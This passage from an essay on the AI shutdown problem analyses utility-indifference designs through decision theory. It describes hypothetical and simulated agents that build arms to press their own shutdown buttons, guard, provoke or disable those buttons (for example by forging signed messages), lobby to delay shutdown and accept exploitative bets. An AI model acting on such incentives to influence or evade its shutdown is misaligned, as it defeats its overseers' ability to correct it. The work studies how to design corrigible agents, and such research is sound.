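The resemblance is only partial. Lewis used the phrase for agents that choose an act because it would be good news about something they cannot affect. The agent with the arm also seeks good news about something it cannot affect, but it gets this news from the button rather than from its own choice, so replacing its decision theory does not stop it from building the arm.

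### The original charge

Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1988, first published in 1981) criticised the best-known decision theory of the time, which Richard Jeffrey had presented in 1965 and which philosophers now call evidential decision theory. It scores an act by the average utility of the outcomes given that the agent performs it, using ordinary conditional probabilities. Jeffrey saw no real difference between preferring an act and preferring to hear that one had performed it, because "you make the news" (quoted in Gallow, *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*). Lewis objected that an agent who follows this theory may choose an act merely to get "good news about matters which you have no control over".

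Causal decision theory scores an act by what it would bring about. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a rational person asks what would happen if they performed each possible act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, they distinguish a score for how welcome the act would be as news from a score for how well it would serve the agent's goals. They argue that only the second is genuine expected utility.

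Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote the causal score in a form that is easy to compare with the evidential one. Let k be one full description of everything the agent's act cannot influence, and let u(k, a) be the utility the agent expects from act a if k is true. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every possible k. The two scores are then:

Evidential score of a = Σ P(k | a) × u(k, a)

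Causal score of a = Σ P(k) × u(k, a)

The effects of the act are part of u(k, a), so evidential and causal decision theory both count them. The theories differ only in the probability they use for k. An evidential agent conditions this probability on performing the act, even though the act cannot influence k, while a causal agent uses the same probability for every act.

### Chocolate and migraine

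The philosopher Huw Price gives a standard example, quoted in *Egan and Agents*, a defence of evidential decision theory. Doctors discover that a bodily state that leads to a migraine also makes people eat chocolate beforehand, and that the chocolate does not cause the migraine. Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Should she eat some this evening?

The example can be given numbers. Suppose that Coco is in the bodily state on 50 evenings out of 100, and that it always leads to a migraine. She eats chocolate on 40 of those 50 evenings, and on 10 of the other 50. The probability of a migraine is therefore 80% given that she eats chocolate and 20% given that she does not. If the chocolate is worth 5 and a migraine −100, the evidential scores are:

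Eat: 5 − (0.8 × 100) = −75

Abstain: −(0.2 × 100) = −20

Evidential decision theory, applied in this simple way, tells Coco to abstain. Causal decision theory keeps the probability of a migraine at 50% for both acts:

Eat: 5 − (0.5 × 100) = −45

Abstain: −(0.5 × 100) = −50

It recommends that she eat the chocolate, because eating gives her 5 whichever state her body is in and doesn't affect whether she gets a headache. *Egan and Agents* accepts that an intelligent person with no training in decision theory would clearly say the same. If Coco abstains, she gives up a pleasure just to have evidence that a headache is less likely.

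Fisher's smoking gene problem has the same structure. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) lists it among the well-known counterexamples to theories like Jeffrey's. In the story, smoking is harmless, but a gene makes its carriers more likely to smoke and to develop cancer. Giving up smoking would be good news about one's genes but wouldn't change them.

### Is the arm an evidential mistake?

The agent that builds an arm to press its button on tails resembles Coco when she abstains. It gives up as much as 5 units for a device that doesn't make heads any more likely. Soares and colleagues write that its behaviour "seems reminiscent" of evidential decision theory, and suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix it. Some later discussions of the shutdown problem go further and treat the fault as an evidential one that causal theories avoid. But Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable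 Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that an agent that follows causal decision theory can manage the news too, because the behaviour doesn't require the agent to condition on its own choices.

One way to test this is to vary the decision theory and the utility function separately. For an evidential agent that maximises only normal utility, U_N, the decision to build the arm is no evidence about a fair coin, so the probability of heads given that it builds the arm is still 50%. Building and watching both score 5, so the agent would not give up even a thousandth of a unit of utility for the arm.

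Now give the combined utility function, U, to a causal agent. Because of the compensation term, an agent with the arm receives 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The causal score of building the arm is therefore

(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 10) = 10,

against 5 for watching. The causal agent builds the arm, exactly as an evidential agent with the same utility function would.

So Thornley is right about the agent that Soares and colleagues defined. Whether it builds the arm depends on its utility function, and changing its decision theory makes no difference. The trouble comes from the average inside the compensation term, E[U_N | not-Press; a1], which is conditional on an event that happens after the agent acts and that the act helps bring about. Thornley admits that his own design, which evaluates options separately for each possible time of shutdown, also gives agents an incentive to manage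 the news.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes the two theories by how they set up a decision table, which leads to the same conclusion. The table has a row for each act and a column for each state of the world, and the states should be independent of the acts. Evidential decision theory requires probabilistic independence, meaning that an act is no evidence about the state, while causal decision theory requires causal independence, meaning that an act has no influence on it. Heads and tails are independent of the arm in both senses, so both theories can use them as columns, and they give the same answer. "The button stays unpressed" is not independent of the arm in either sense, so under either theory, an agent can't compare its acts by looking at that column alone.

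The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who makes a related mistake. He reasons that studying for his exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he decides not to study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. The agent with the arm instead overlooks that its act changes how often heads and tails occur within the unpressed column.

Soares and colleagues' comparison fits better when applied to the imaginary agent in Theorem 5, which maximises U_N and is sure the button will stay unpressed. For that agent, building a reliable arm would be evidence of heads, just as abstaining is evidence that Coco will have no migraine. An evidential version of the agent would build the arm to get this news. A causal version would use the same probability of heads to score both actions, so it would see no advantage in the arm. The compensated agent behaves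 like the evidential version, but it doesn't share the belief that the button will stay unpressed, and it builds the arm under either evidential or causal decision theory.

The two agents also control different things. Coco can decide whether she receives the good news of having abstained, but she cannot change how strongly abstaining is linked to her health. The agent with the arm cannot decide how the coin lands, and so cannot decide whether the button stays unpressed, but it can decide how much an unpressed button reveals about the coin. Its compensation then rewards it as if it had received the good news, even after tails.

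### Three ways of supposing

An agent can suppose three different things: that it performs a certain act, that a later event has occurred, or that somebody has intervened to make that event occur. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. In causal modelling notation, do(not-Press) means that an intervention keeps the button unpressed.

The earlier example of the late bus shows how conditioning and intervening differ. A punctual bus was evidence of a dry day because rain often delayed it. Suppose the bus company now gives the bus its own lane, so that it runs on time in any weather. A punctual bus is then no longer evidence about the weather, and the probability of a dry day stays at 70%.

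The same applies to the arm. If the button merely happens to stay unpressed, the coin must have landed heads. If somebody holds the button up so the arm cannot move it, the button stays unpressed even after tails, so the probability of heads is still 50%.

The table compares the three suppositions in two situations: the coin toss and the earlier choice between leaving the button alone and guarding it. If the button is left alone, the chance of a press is 50% and the job is worth 10. Guarding it lowers the chance to 10% and the job's value to 9. The job is worth nothing after a press. Each entry is the expected normal utility under the supposition at the top of the column.

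| First action | Given the act | Given the act and not-Press | Given the act and do(not-Press) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin: watch | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coin: build the arm | 5 | **10** | 5 |
| Job: leave the button alone | 5 | **10** | **10** |
| Job: guard the button | **8.1** | 9 | 9 |

An agent that maximises the first column has no reason to build the arm, but it guards its button because 8.1 is more than 5. This is the original shutdown problem, and it arises under both decision theories. The agent with the 2015 formula maximises the second column. It leaves the button alone when it has a job to do, but it builds the arm. In the third column, leaving the button alone scores higher than guarding it, and building the arm adds nothing.

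Conditioning on an unpressed button therefore makes the agent ignore what it would lose by being shut down, as the designers wanted, but it also has the unwanted effect of filtering out the bad tosses. In these examples, an intervention removes the loss from shutdown without filtering out the bad tosses, so several later designs use interventions.

The table also makes Soares and colleagues' suggestion about counterfactual reasoning more precise. Causal decision theory in effect treats the agent's own act as an intervention. If a waiter gave Coco chocolate on randomly chosen evenings, her eating it would be no evidence about her health, and the probability of a migraine would stay at 50%. But treating the act as an intervention does not help with the arm, because the agent's choice was already no evidence about the coin. Counterfactual reasoning has to replace conditioning on the button inside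 the compensation term.

### Is managing the news always irrational?

Lewis acknowledged that many philosophers who understood the issues very well disagreed with him. Much of the dispute concerns Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Gallow's version, a game-show contestant can open one door or both. The second door always hides $10,000. The first hides $1,000,000 if a computer predicted that the contestant would open only that door, and nothing if it predicted they would open both. The computer's predictions are right 51% of the time, and the money is already in place when the contestant chooses.

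The evidential score of opening only the first door is 51% of $1,000,000, or $510,000. The score of opening both is 49% of $1,010,000 plus 51% of $10,000, or $500,000. So evidential decision theory recommends opening only the first door and forgoing the $10,000 behind the second. Causal decision theory recommends opening both doors, because whatever is behind the first, the contestant gains $10,000 by opening the second as well.

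The main argument for opening one door is that people who do so end up richer on average. Causal theorists reply that the game rewards irrational people. A contestant who could prepare in advance might benefit from becoming the kind of person who opens one door, but once the money is in place, opening both still adds $10,000. Even if the prediction were certain to be right, causal theorists would say that a contestant who opened one door could have had $10,000 more.

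Other defenders of evidential decision theory deny that it leads to the unwelcome advice. Eells (1982) developed the tickle defence. Suppose the bodily state makes Coco eat chocolate only by giving her a craving, and that so far she has always eaten chocolate when she had the craving and never otherwise. If she notices a craving this evening, she already knows that she has an 80% chance of a migraine, and her choice adds no evidence. Eating then scores 5 − 80 = −75 and abstaining scores −80, so she should eat according to evidential decision theory. If she notices no craving, eating scores −15 and abstaining scores −20, so she should still eat.

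Gallow agrees that such feelings can be informative, but gives three reasons why they won't always save the theory. People may not be able to observe their own beliefs and desires accurately. Even if they can, they may not know how these will determine their choice, so the choice may still tell them something new. And a decision theory should also apply to people who act without reflecting and so have not used this evidence.

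Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) is a more recent contribution from the evidential side. Gallow cites it among the works that reject his conclusions about Newcomb's problem. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory, but that Ahmed has found other examples that support the evidential theory. He concludes that we need a new account to get all the cases right. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that Gibbard and Harper's counterfactual approach may be much closer to evidential decision theory than it first appears. If so, causal theorists would have to accept the similarity or define their theory without counterfactuals.

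Gallow accepts Lewis's charge but thinks that an agent should manage some kinds of news. In one of his examples, Death has predicted whether a traveller will go to Aleppo or Damascus, and is waiting in the predicted city. The traveller has a 40% chance of surviving given that they go to Aleppo, and a 10% chance given that they go to Damascus. Causal decision theory recommends Aleppo until the traveller is more than 80% sure of going there, and then recommends Damascus. This advice is unstable because the theory ignores what the choice indicates about where Death is waiting. Gallow's revised theory favours an act if choosing it brings news that the act would make things better, and ignores news about how good things already were.

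None of these arguments gives an agent that cares only about normal utility a reason to build the arm. People who open one door in Newcomb's problem can at least point out that they end up richer. Agents that build the arm get no more normal utility on average than agents that only watch, and they get less if building it uses up anything of value. Gallow's theory doesn't favour the arm either, since building it doesn't improve the agent's prospects under U_N. The tickle defence doesn't remove the incentive created by the 2015 formula, because the link between an unpressed button and heads runs through the arm. An unpressed button still implies heads however well the agent knows its own inclinations, so the formula still assigns the arm a value of 10.

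## In what sense is the agent irrational?

An agent that gives up 4 units to build the arm chooses well by its own utility function, U, but badly by the normal utility function, U_N. Its beliefs about the coin and the arm are true, and it correctly predicts that it will receive 6 under U however the coin lands, whereas watching would give it 5 on average. Decision theorists usually take an agent's utilities as given and ask whether its choices fit those utilities and its beliefs, as this agent's choices do.

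Under the true odds, the arm lowers the expected value of U_N from 5 to 1. When the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent counts 6 units, but nobody else gains anything. The programmers therefore have good reason to reject the design, even though the agent carries it out perfectly.

### Acting as if on a false belief

Acting as if something were impossible can be useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief, and illustrate it with a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert where only adults may drink. Half of the attendees are adults, and the robot can correctly judge from looks whether someone is an adult two times in three. A human checks 1% of attendees at random, corrects any wrong wristband and penalises the robot for it. The robot later works at the bar, where it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It therefore gives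 everyone a wristband, which earns it an average of 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.5 if it judged people honestly.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to count the robot's rewards only in cases where the human checks. The robot still knows that a check is unlikely, but it now acts as if one were certain, and gives wristbands only to people it thinks are adults.

Their Theorem 13 explains why this works. Let Z be an event whose probability the agent cannot change, and suppose its reward is a constant, c, whenever Z occurs and R otherwise. The agent then expects

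P(Z) × c + P(not-Z) × E[R | not-Z].

Since both probabilities are fixed, the agent can only improve the last term, which is also the term an agent that believed Z impossible would maximise. If the agent could change P(Z), a constant reward would give it a reason to cause or prevent Z, as in the earlier examples. The 2015 formula makes Z worth E[R | not-Z] instead, so the agent acts as if Z were impossible even when it can influence Z.

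The compensated agent acts as if it believed the button would stay unpressed, but only until the press. Then it accepts what it sees and shuts down. So even if acting in every way as if one believed something amounts to believing it, this agent does not have the false belief. *JFK was not assassinated prior probability zero events* describes how an agent with a real false belief might respond to contrary evidence. That agent gives zero probability to President Kennedy's assassination. As the evidence accumulates, it eventually concludes that an unrepeatable and undetectable miracle killed him, and from then on its predictions are almost the same as anyone else's. An agent that gave zero probability to a press might similarly explain away its pressed button, perhaps by blaming a faulty sensor, and it would be hard to predict when it would shut down.

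*False Thermodynamic Miracles* extends the idea to almost any belief. An AI receives a signal through a wire, and its actions matter to it only if an extremely unlikely event has overwritten the signal with an identical one. The AI knows that the signal almost certainly came through normally, but it plans as if the signal had been overwritten. By changing what is at the other end of the wire, designers could make the AI act on many different assumptions without giving it a false belief.

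The compensated agent can choose badly before the button is pressed even if its beliefs are true. Theorem 5 implies that the agent will make any foolish bet that a U_N-maximiser would make if it were sure the button would stay unpressed.

### Side bets and doomed investments

Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that pays 1 util if the button stays unpressed and costs 1,000 if anyone presses it. (The figures are illustrative arithmetic, as are those for the investments below.) The agent thinks a press is 90% likely, and the bet doesn't affect that chance. An agent that maximised plain expected normal utility would value the bet at

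(0.1 × 1) − (0.9 × 1,000) = −899.9

and refuse it. It would accept only if the chance of a press were below 1 in 1,001. The compensated agent values the bet at 1 and accepts it however likely the press is, as long as the press isn't certain.

The compensation term, f, covers the whole loss from the bet. Suppose that without the bet, normal operation is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 5 in shutdown utility, so f is 5. If the agent accepts the bet, normal operation is worth 11 when the button stays unpressed. If the loss of 1,000 also counts in shutdown utility, shutting down is worth 5 − 1,000 = −995, and f becomes 11 − (−995) = 1,006. After a press, the agent loses the 1,000 but still receives −995 + 1,006 = 11.

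This problem is separate from managing the news, because the bet doesn't make an unpressed button evidence of anything else. An agent that supposed an intervention had kept the button unpressed would also value the bet at 1, as would an agent with the version of indifference Armstrong proposed in 2010. His correction compares worlds with the same history up to a chance event, and the agent has accepted the bet in all of them. The worlds where it loses the bet therefore receive the same average value as the worlds where it wins.

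Indifference also distorts decisions about timing. In his 2015 paper, Armstrong considers an agent that will soon switch from one utility function, u, to another, v. It can increase u by an amount a now or by b later, after it has stopped caring about u. His Lemma 4.4 shows that it waits whenever b is greater than a, and so never collects either amount. It waits because it plans as if it would go on maximising u, without preparing for the switch.

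Suppose a task is worth 10 if the agent finishes it today and 11 if it waits until tomorrow, and there is a 99% chance that someone will press the button tonight. Waiting then has an expected normal utility of only 0.11, but the agent waits because its compensation after a press would be based on the 11. Waiting is the right choice by U_N only if the chance of a press is below about 9%.

Armstrong acknowledges that such an agent will also sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain in what it values now. He calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, but accepts that it may be undesirable. The same trade-off explains why the agent won't give up anything to keep its machines responsive to the button, as Soares and colleagues prove in Theorem 6.

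If presses are rare, the agent will seldom lose much by waiting. Its expected losses from bets can still be large, because the stakes can rise as the chance of a press falls. If the chance of a press is one in a million, a bet that loses a billion utils when the button is pressed has an expected loss of 1,000 utils. The agent would accept that bet for a gain of 1 util when the button stays unpressed.

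### A failure of Independence

The agent's choices also conflict with Independence, one of the axioms that economists and philosophers use to justify expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy a few conditions, including Independence, the agent can be represented as maximising the expectation of some utility function. Under Independence, an agent that prefers lottery Y to lottery X should also prefer a half-and-half mixture of Y and any third lottery, Z, to the same mixture of X and Z.

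In the usual argument for Independence, a coin toss decides which half of the chosen mixture the agent gets. On tails it gets Z whichever mixture it chose, so its choice matters only on heads, where it would rather have Y.

The compensated agent values a lottery at its average normal utility in the unpressed cases. Suppose X leaves the button unpressed and gives 5 for sure. Y has a 90% chance of a press and a 10% chance of leaving the button unpressed and giving 6. Z leaves the button unpressed and gives 0.

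| Lottery | Chance of a press | Outcomes with the button unpressed | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 5 (100%) | 5 |
| Y | 90% | 6 (10%) | **6** |
| Half X, half Z | 0% | 5 (50%), 0 (50%) | **2.5** |
| Half Y, half Z | 45% | 6 (5%), 0 (50%) | 0.55 |

The agent prefers Y to X, but it prefers the mixture with X to the mixture with Y. This remains true if we add a tiny chance of a press to X so that f is always defined.

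The order reverses because the agent ignores cases where the button is pressed, and these make up most of Y. When the agent considers Y on its own, it counts only the 10% chance of getting 6. In the mixture of Y and Z, that chance falls to 5% and Z contributes 50%, so Z makes up ten elevenths of the cases that count. In the mixture of X and Z, Z makes up only half. The coin argument for Independence depends on each half of a mixture keeping its share of the weight, but conditioning on an unpressed button changes the shares.

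### Why U is still a utility function

The reversal violates Independence when every press counts as the same outcome, as in the table. U distinguishes between presses because f depends on the agent's first action. A press after choosing Y is worth 6, and a press after choosing the mixture of Y and Z is worth about 0.55. If these are different outcomes, the second lottery isn't a mixture of Y and Z, so Independence doesn't apply to the reversal. This is therefore consistent with the earlier claim that the agent maximises the expectation of U, which requires it to satisfy Independence.

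Designers can't avoid this by giving every press the same value. An example in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* helps to show why. An agent must send a courier to either Northland or Southland and bet on which will win. Whichever country receives the courier has only a 10% chance of winning. A correct bet is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the agent loses 0.1 if it sends the courier to the country it didn't bet on.

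If the agent sends the courier to one country and bets on the other, its expected utility is 0.8. If it bets on the country that receives the courier, its expected utility is 0.1. But an agent that ignored its own influence on the winner would choose the second kind of plan, because sending the courier to the country it bet on would raise its utility by 0.1 whichever country won.

Suppose the designers tried to produce this indifference by adding a fixed amount to the agent's utility whenever Northland won. An agent betting on Northland would send the courier there only if the amount were below −0.875, and an agent betting on Southland would send the courier to Southland only if it were above 0.875, so no single amount works for both. The 2015 formula succeeds because it calculates a separate amount for each action.

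That calculation also makes U an unusual utility function. As *Utility vs Probability* explains, the balancing amount depends on the AI's own probability estimates. An ordinary agent that changes its mind about how reliable an arm is will revise its expectations but not its utilities, whereas the compensated agent will also change the value it assigns to being switched off after building the arm.

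So the fact that the agent maximises U is little reason to think its choices are good. Armstrong notes that any agent that makes decisions can be modelled as maximising some utility function, if the function can be complicated enough. Someone who judges the agent by U accepts that shutting down after a gamble that looks lucky is worth more than shutting down after one that doesn't. The programmers have no reason to accept this, since the agent is switched off in both cases.

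### Can anyone exploit the agent?

Economists often test preferences by asking whether a trader could exploit them with a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. Whether a money pump works on the compensated agent depends on whether its designers recalculate f.

Suppose the agent holds the mixture of Y and Z, and a coin toss will decide which it gets. Before the toss, a trader offers to replace Y with X for a fee of 1. The agent accepts, because the new mixture is worth 1.5 after the fee, compared with about 0.55 for the old one. The coin lands heads, so the agent gets X, worth 4 after the fee. Suppose the designers now recalculate f from scratch, so that the agent considers only the unpressed cases that are still possible. The trader offers to change X back to Y for another 0.5. The agent accepts,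 because Y would then be worth 4.5. It has paid 1.5 in total to end up with Y, which it would have had without trading.

If f stays as it was before the toss, the pump fails. A press is then worth only 1.5 to the agent, so switching back to Y would give it (0.1 × 4.5) + (0.9 × 1.5) = 1.8. The agent therefore keeps X. An agent that maximises one unchanging U never makes a series of trades that leaves it worse off as measured by U.

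The agent with the recalculated f could also avoid the problem by making a plan before the toss and keeping to it. Thornley recommends this strategy, known as resolute choice, for agents that depart from the standard axioms in a different way. These agents have no preference between some options, even when one of them is slightly improved. Some philosophers consider resolute choice irrational because it lets past events affect which of two options an agent prefers. Thornley replies that this matters little for artificial agents, as long as designers can train them to choose this way.

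No such plan protects the agent from the side bet, which takes only one trade. Anyone who thinks the press is likely can offer the bet and expect to profit. If the chance of a press is 90%, they would gain 899.9 on average, assuming utils could be exchanged for money at a fixed rate. The agent doesn't count this as a loss, so it falls on whoever owns the resources the agent has staked.

Someone who can press the button is best placed to exploit the agent. They could offer the bet, wait for the agent to accept and then press the button. An ordinary gambler with 1,000 at stake would refuse to bet against such a person, or would at least guard the button. The compensated agent accepts the bet unless it is certain that the button will be pressed, and after accepting, it spends nothing on preventing the press.

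## Can the compensation be calculated so that the incentive disappears?

The agent gains nothing from the arm if designers compensate it for what it would actually have achieved by carrying on. After tails it would have achieved nothing, so it gets nothing. Several researchers have arrived at versions of this repair. It removes the incentive to manage the news, but the agent can still have reasons to influence its button. In most versions, the agent also has no reason to keep the machines it builds under human control.

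### Compensation for the actual result

The 2015 formula calculates f from the agent's first action alone. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent's bonus is still 10, the average over cases in which the coin landed heads. A simple repair makes f depend on the observation, o, as well:

U = U_N, if not-Press

U = U_S + f(a1, o), if Press

with

f(a1, o) = max U_N(a1, o, a2) − max U_S(a1, o, a2).

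Each maximum is the highest score the agent could get on that utility function by choosing its second action. The bonus is now the score the agent could have achieved by carrying on after the exact observation it made, and the penalty is the score it can achieve by shutting down.

Suppose the agent builds the arm and the coin lands tails. Carrying on would be worth 0 and shutting down is worth 5, so f is 0 − 5 = −5. The agent shuts down and receives 5 − 5 = 0. After heads it receives 10, so building the arm scores

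(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5,

the same as watching. If the arm costs anything at all, the agent won't build it. It also has no reason to remove an arm that presses the button on heads, because a press after heads now pays 10.

The agent still shuts down when someone presses the button, because f doesn't depend on what the agent does next. The repaired formula contains no average over unpressed cases, so it is defined even when a press is certain. The one-in-a-million lottery ticket is worth 1 util again, however reliable the subagent is. In effect, the agent chooses its first action as if it would go on maximising U_N after a press. Under the 2015 formula, it chooses as if there would be no press, so it ignores every case in which the arm has pressed the button.

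The same idea works when a press can come at any time. Suppose a driver is taking a parcel to the airport and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when she arrives. Her dispatcher may call and send her to the harbour instead, on the same terms. When the call comes, the firm works out how long each journey would take from where she is, in current traffic, and adjusts her pay by the difference. If she is 25 minutes from the airport and 40 from the harbour, she gets an extra £15. She has no reason to avoid the call or to bring it about, even when she is stuck in traffic, because the firm allows for the traffic. If the firm instead paid her the average earnings of trips without a call, as in the 2015 formula, she would gain by getting the dispatcher to call whenever she was stuck.

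The firm has to calculate the compensation from the driver's own estimates. If she expects the harbour to take 40 minutes but the firm's map gives 50, the firm will add £25 for a detour that she expects to cost her £15, and she will hope for the call. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise say that designers should calculate an artificial agent's compensation from the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong.

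### Two designs that use the actual history

Armstrong and O'Rourke worked out this kind of payment for an agent that maximises one reward, R, until time t and another, R′, afterwards. Immediately after the change, it receives a corrective reward:

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h)

h is everything the agent has done and observed so far. V*(R, h) is the most R it could expect from that point on, and V(R′, h) is the amount of R′ it expects given how it will really behave. Their Theorem 17 states that the agent acts optimally for R before the change and for R′ after it. If the change came after the coin toss, h would include the result, or at least the press that revealed it, so the agent would get no bonus for tails.

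In the concert example, the corrective reward stops the robot from giving everyone a wristband, because while it works at the door it now weighs only the penalties for mistakes. Giving a wristband to someone who looks adult carries an average penalty of 1/300, compared with 2/300 for withholding one. For someone who looks young, the penalties are reversed. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to people who look adult, and at the bar it still serves anyone with a wristband.

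Holtman recalls this design as correct, but only for a particular case. Definition 16, which sets out the corrective reward, fixes the time of the change in advance, whereas people can press a shutdown button whenever they like. His own 2019 design pays the compensation at whatever step the press occurs. If x is the state of the world when someone has just pressed the button, the correction is

f(x) = V(normal, x) − V(shutdown, x).

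The first term is what an agent with only the normal reward would achieve from x, and the second is what an agent with only the shutdown reward would achieve.

In Holtman's simulated car factory, petrol cars earn 2 each before the button is pressed and −2 afterwards, while electric cars always earn 1. If the agent doesn't lobby them, people press the button after the sixth step. An uncorrected agent lobbied to delay the press whenever it had any power to do so. The agent with the new correction never lobbied, even when a single lobbying action could have moved the press by five steps.

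He also gave it the gamble with the arm. It refused when the chance of winning was 30% or 40%, was indifferent at 50%, and accepted at 60% and 70%, as an agent that looks only at the odds should. The agent with the 2015 formula had gambled every time.

Holtman still counts the accepted gambles as a failure, because each one came with an arm that used no resources and might press the button. If the arm did use resources, and the agent could take the same gamble without building it, he expects the agent would leave it out. A repair of this kind can at most make the agent indifferent to the arm.

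### Why an intervention alone only halves the incentive

The most direct way to follow Soares and colleagues' suggestion of counterfactual reasoning is to put an intervention where the 2015 formula had a condition. One such formula adds the missing utility function to each branch:

U = U_N + E[U_S | do(Press); a1], if not-Press

U = U_S + E[U_N | do(not-Press); a1], if Press

An agent that ends up in one branch is therefore also credited with what it could have expected in the other.

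This removes the incentive only if the designers also hold the coin fixed. Suppose they take the averages before the toss, as the formula literally requires. These figures are illustrative, not published results. Shutting down is worth 5 whatever the coin does, and E[U_N | do(not-Press)] is 5 with or without the arm. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 + 5 = 10 in both branches. If it builds the arm, it receives 10 + 5 = 15 after heads and 5 + 5 = 10 after tails, an average of 12.5. Without the 5 units of shutdown utility included in every case, the arm scores 7.5 and watching scores 5.

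The agent keeps the full 10 after heads, and after tails it gets the average of 5 instead of 0. Under the 2015 formula, it got 10 after tails. The incentive is now half as large, and the agent would give up as much as 2.5 for the arm.

The table compares the three calculations. The last column gives the value of the lottery ticket to an agent with a perfect subagent, again leaving out shutdown utility.

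| Basis of the bonus after a press | Bonus after tails, with the arm | Value of the arm | Most the agent would pay for the arm | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the unpressed cases | 10 | **10** | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| Average under an intervention, before the toss | 5 | **7.5** | 2.5 | about 2 |
| Actual result | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

If a gamble has no negative outcomes, the compensation in the middle row can at most double its value, so a rare win no longer looks certain. The effect is more serious when the agent can lose. A fair bet to win or lose 1,000 utils is worth 0 on average. An agent that has its button pressed after every loss would receive 1,000 for a win and the average of 0 for a loss. It would therefore value the bet at 500 and prefer it to a safe job worth 499.

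Holtman traces this incentive to calculating the correction from one step before the button press. He tried a version that drops the conditions on the button but still calculates both averages from the state before the press. It behaved better than the 2015 formula in the lobbying test, but at high lobbying power the agent tried to bring the press forward. To calculate the correction, the simulator replayed the last action before the press, when the agent had built nine petrol cars. These counted for 18 under the normal reward and −18 under the shutdown reward, so the correction included a bonus of 36, which the agent had an incentive to collect as soon as possible.

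The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed the do-operator, distinguishes interventions from counterfactuals, and this distinction explains what the middle row lacks. An intervention still averages over everything uncertain, whereas a counterfactual starts from what has happened. If the coin has landed tails, the agent would have achieved 0 with the button unpressed and the same toss. The arm's value then falls back to 5.

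Holtman now thinks the 2015 design failed because it used a conditional probability where it needed a Pearl counterfactual. In 2019 he partly blamed a simplification in the paper's model, which places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it. The coin case supports his later view as an explanation of managing the news, because the bonus for tails depends entirely on whether the calculation keeps the result of the actual toss.

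Designers can also leave the toss uncertain if they score the whole first action under interventions, adding E[U_N | do(not-Press); a1] to E[U_S | do(Press); a1]. Building the arm then scores 5 + 5 = 10, and so does watching. This is close to what Carey and Everitt call causal indifference, which they credit to a 2016 proposal by Taylor. The incentive remains only when an agent can collect the real 10 for heads and the imagined average for tails.

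### Bets on the button

Compensation for the actual result loses one advantage of the 2015 formula. Suppose a bystander promises the agent's project a gift worth 5 utils if the button stays unpressed. In the earlier example, guarding the button lowers the chance of a press from 50% to 10% and the job's value from 10 to 9. (This example is also illustrative arithmetic.) After a press, the agent is compensated for what carrying on would really have been worth, and by then the gift is lost. The two actions score:

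Leave the button alone: 10 + (0.5 × 5) = 12.5

Guard the button: 9 + (0.9 × 5) = 13.5

The agent therefore guards its button, as it would for any gift worth more than 2.5. If the bystander instead promised the gift only if the button was pressed, provoking the programmers to press it would score 13.5 for the same reason. An agent with the 2015 formula would leave the button alone in both cases.

This can happen without anyone offering a gift, because normal utility can depend on the button in many ways. Holtman let his corrected agent press or disable its button at the third step, and varied how many cars it made in the process. If doing either lowered production by 1%, the agent left the button alone. If production was unchanged, it was indifferent, and if production rose by 1%, it pressed or disabled the button.

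His answer is to make interference hard. In one arrangement, an operations centre keeps sending the agent signed messages that let it keep using its normal reward, and the agent treats a break in the messages as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to forge the messages by breaking the encryption or stealing the key. A large enough gift would still make that worth the effort.

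*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a similar weakness in what it calls a very naive version of indifference. In this version, the reward for shutting down equals the reward the system would expect once it had reached a state with a button. The system may still prefer a route that avoids such states, or turn itself into a system without a button. In the paper's example, it accepts shutdown only because the detour is slightly worse for it.

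If the compensation counts the real effects of a press, the agent avoids foolish bets. It values the side bet described earlier exactly as a maximiser of plain expected normal utility would, and refuses it when a press is likely.

Designs based on an intervention have the opposite strengths. They ignore the real chance of a press, so a bystander's promise gives the agent no reason to guard the button, but anyone can exploit the agent with the right offer. Suppose someone is certain to press the button, and a stranger asks the agent for 1 util now, promising 2 in return if the button stays unpressed. The agent evaluates the deal by imagining an intervention that keeps the button unpressed, so it values the deal at −1 + 2 = 1 and accepts. The button is then pressed, and the agent loses 1 util and gets nothing in return.

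Some researchers call this blackmail, although the stranger makes no threat. Unlike the 2015 formula, the intervention is defined even when a press is certain, so the agent pays even when it knows it will never receive the money. Holding a coin fixed doesn't help, because the promise depends on the button, which the intervention changes.

Designers could try to narrow the intervention. In a press, people push a physical button and a signal reaches the agent. If the intervention changes only the signal, the agent still believes that people pushed the button, so it will refuse a promise that depends on what they do. But the stranger could tie the promise to the signal instead, and the agent would pay. To prevent this, the agent would have to reason as if nothing in the world could respond to the signal, which is another false assumption that somebody could exploit.

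Removing the incentive to influence the button therefore conflicts with choosing bets well. An agent that values a bet using the true chance of a press, and accounts for its own effect on that chance, has a reason to change it, while one that ignores the true chance will accept bad bets.

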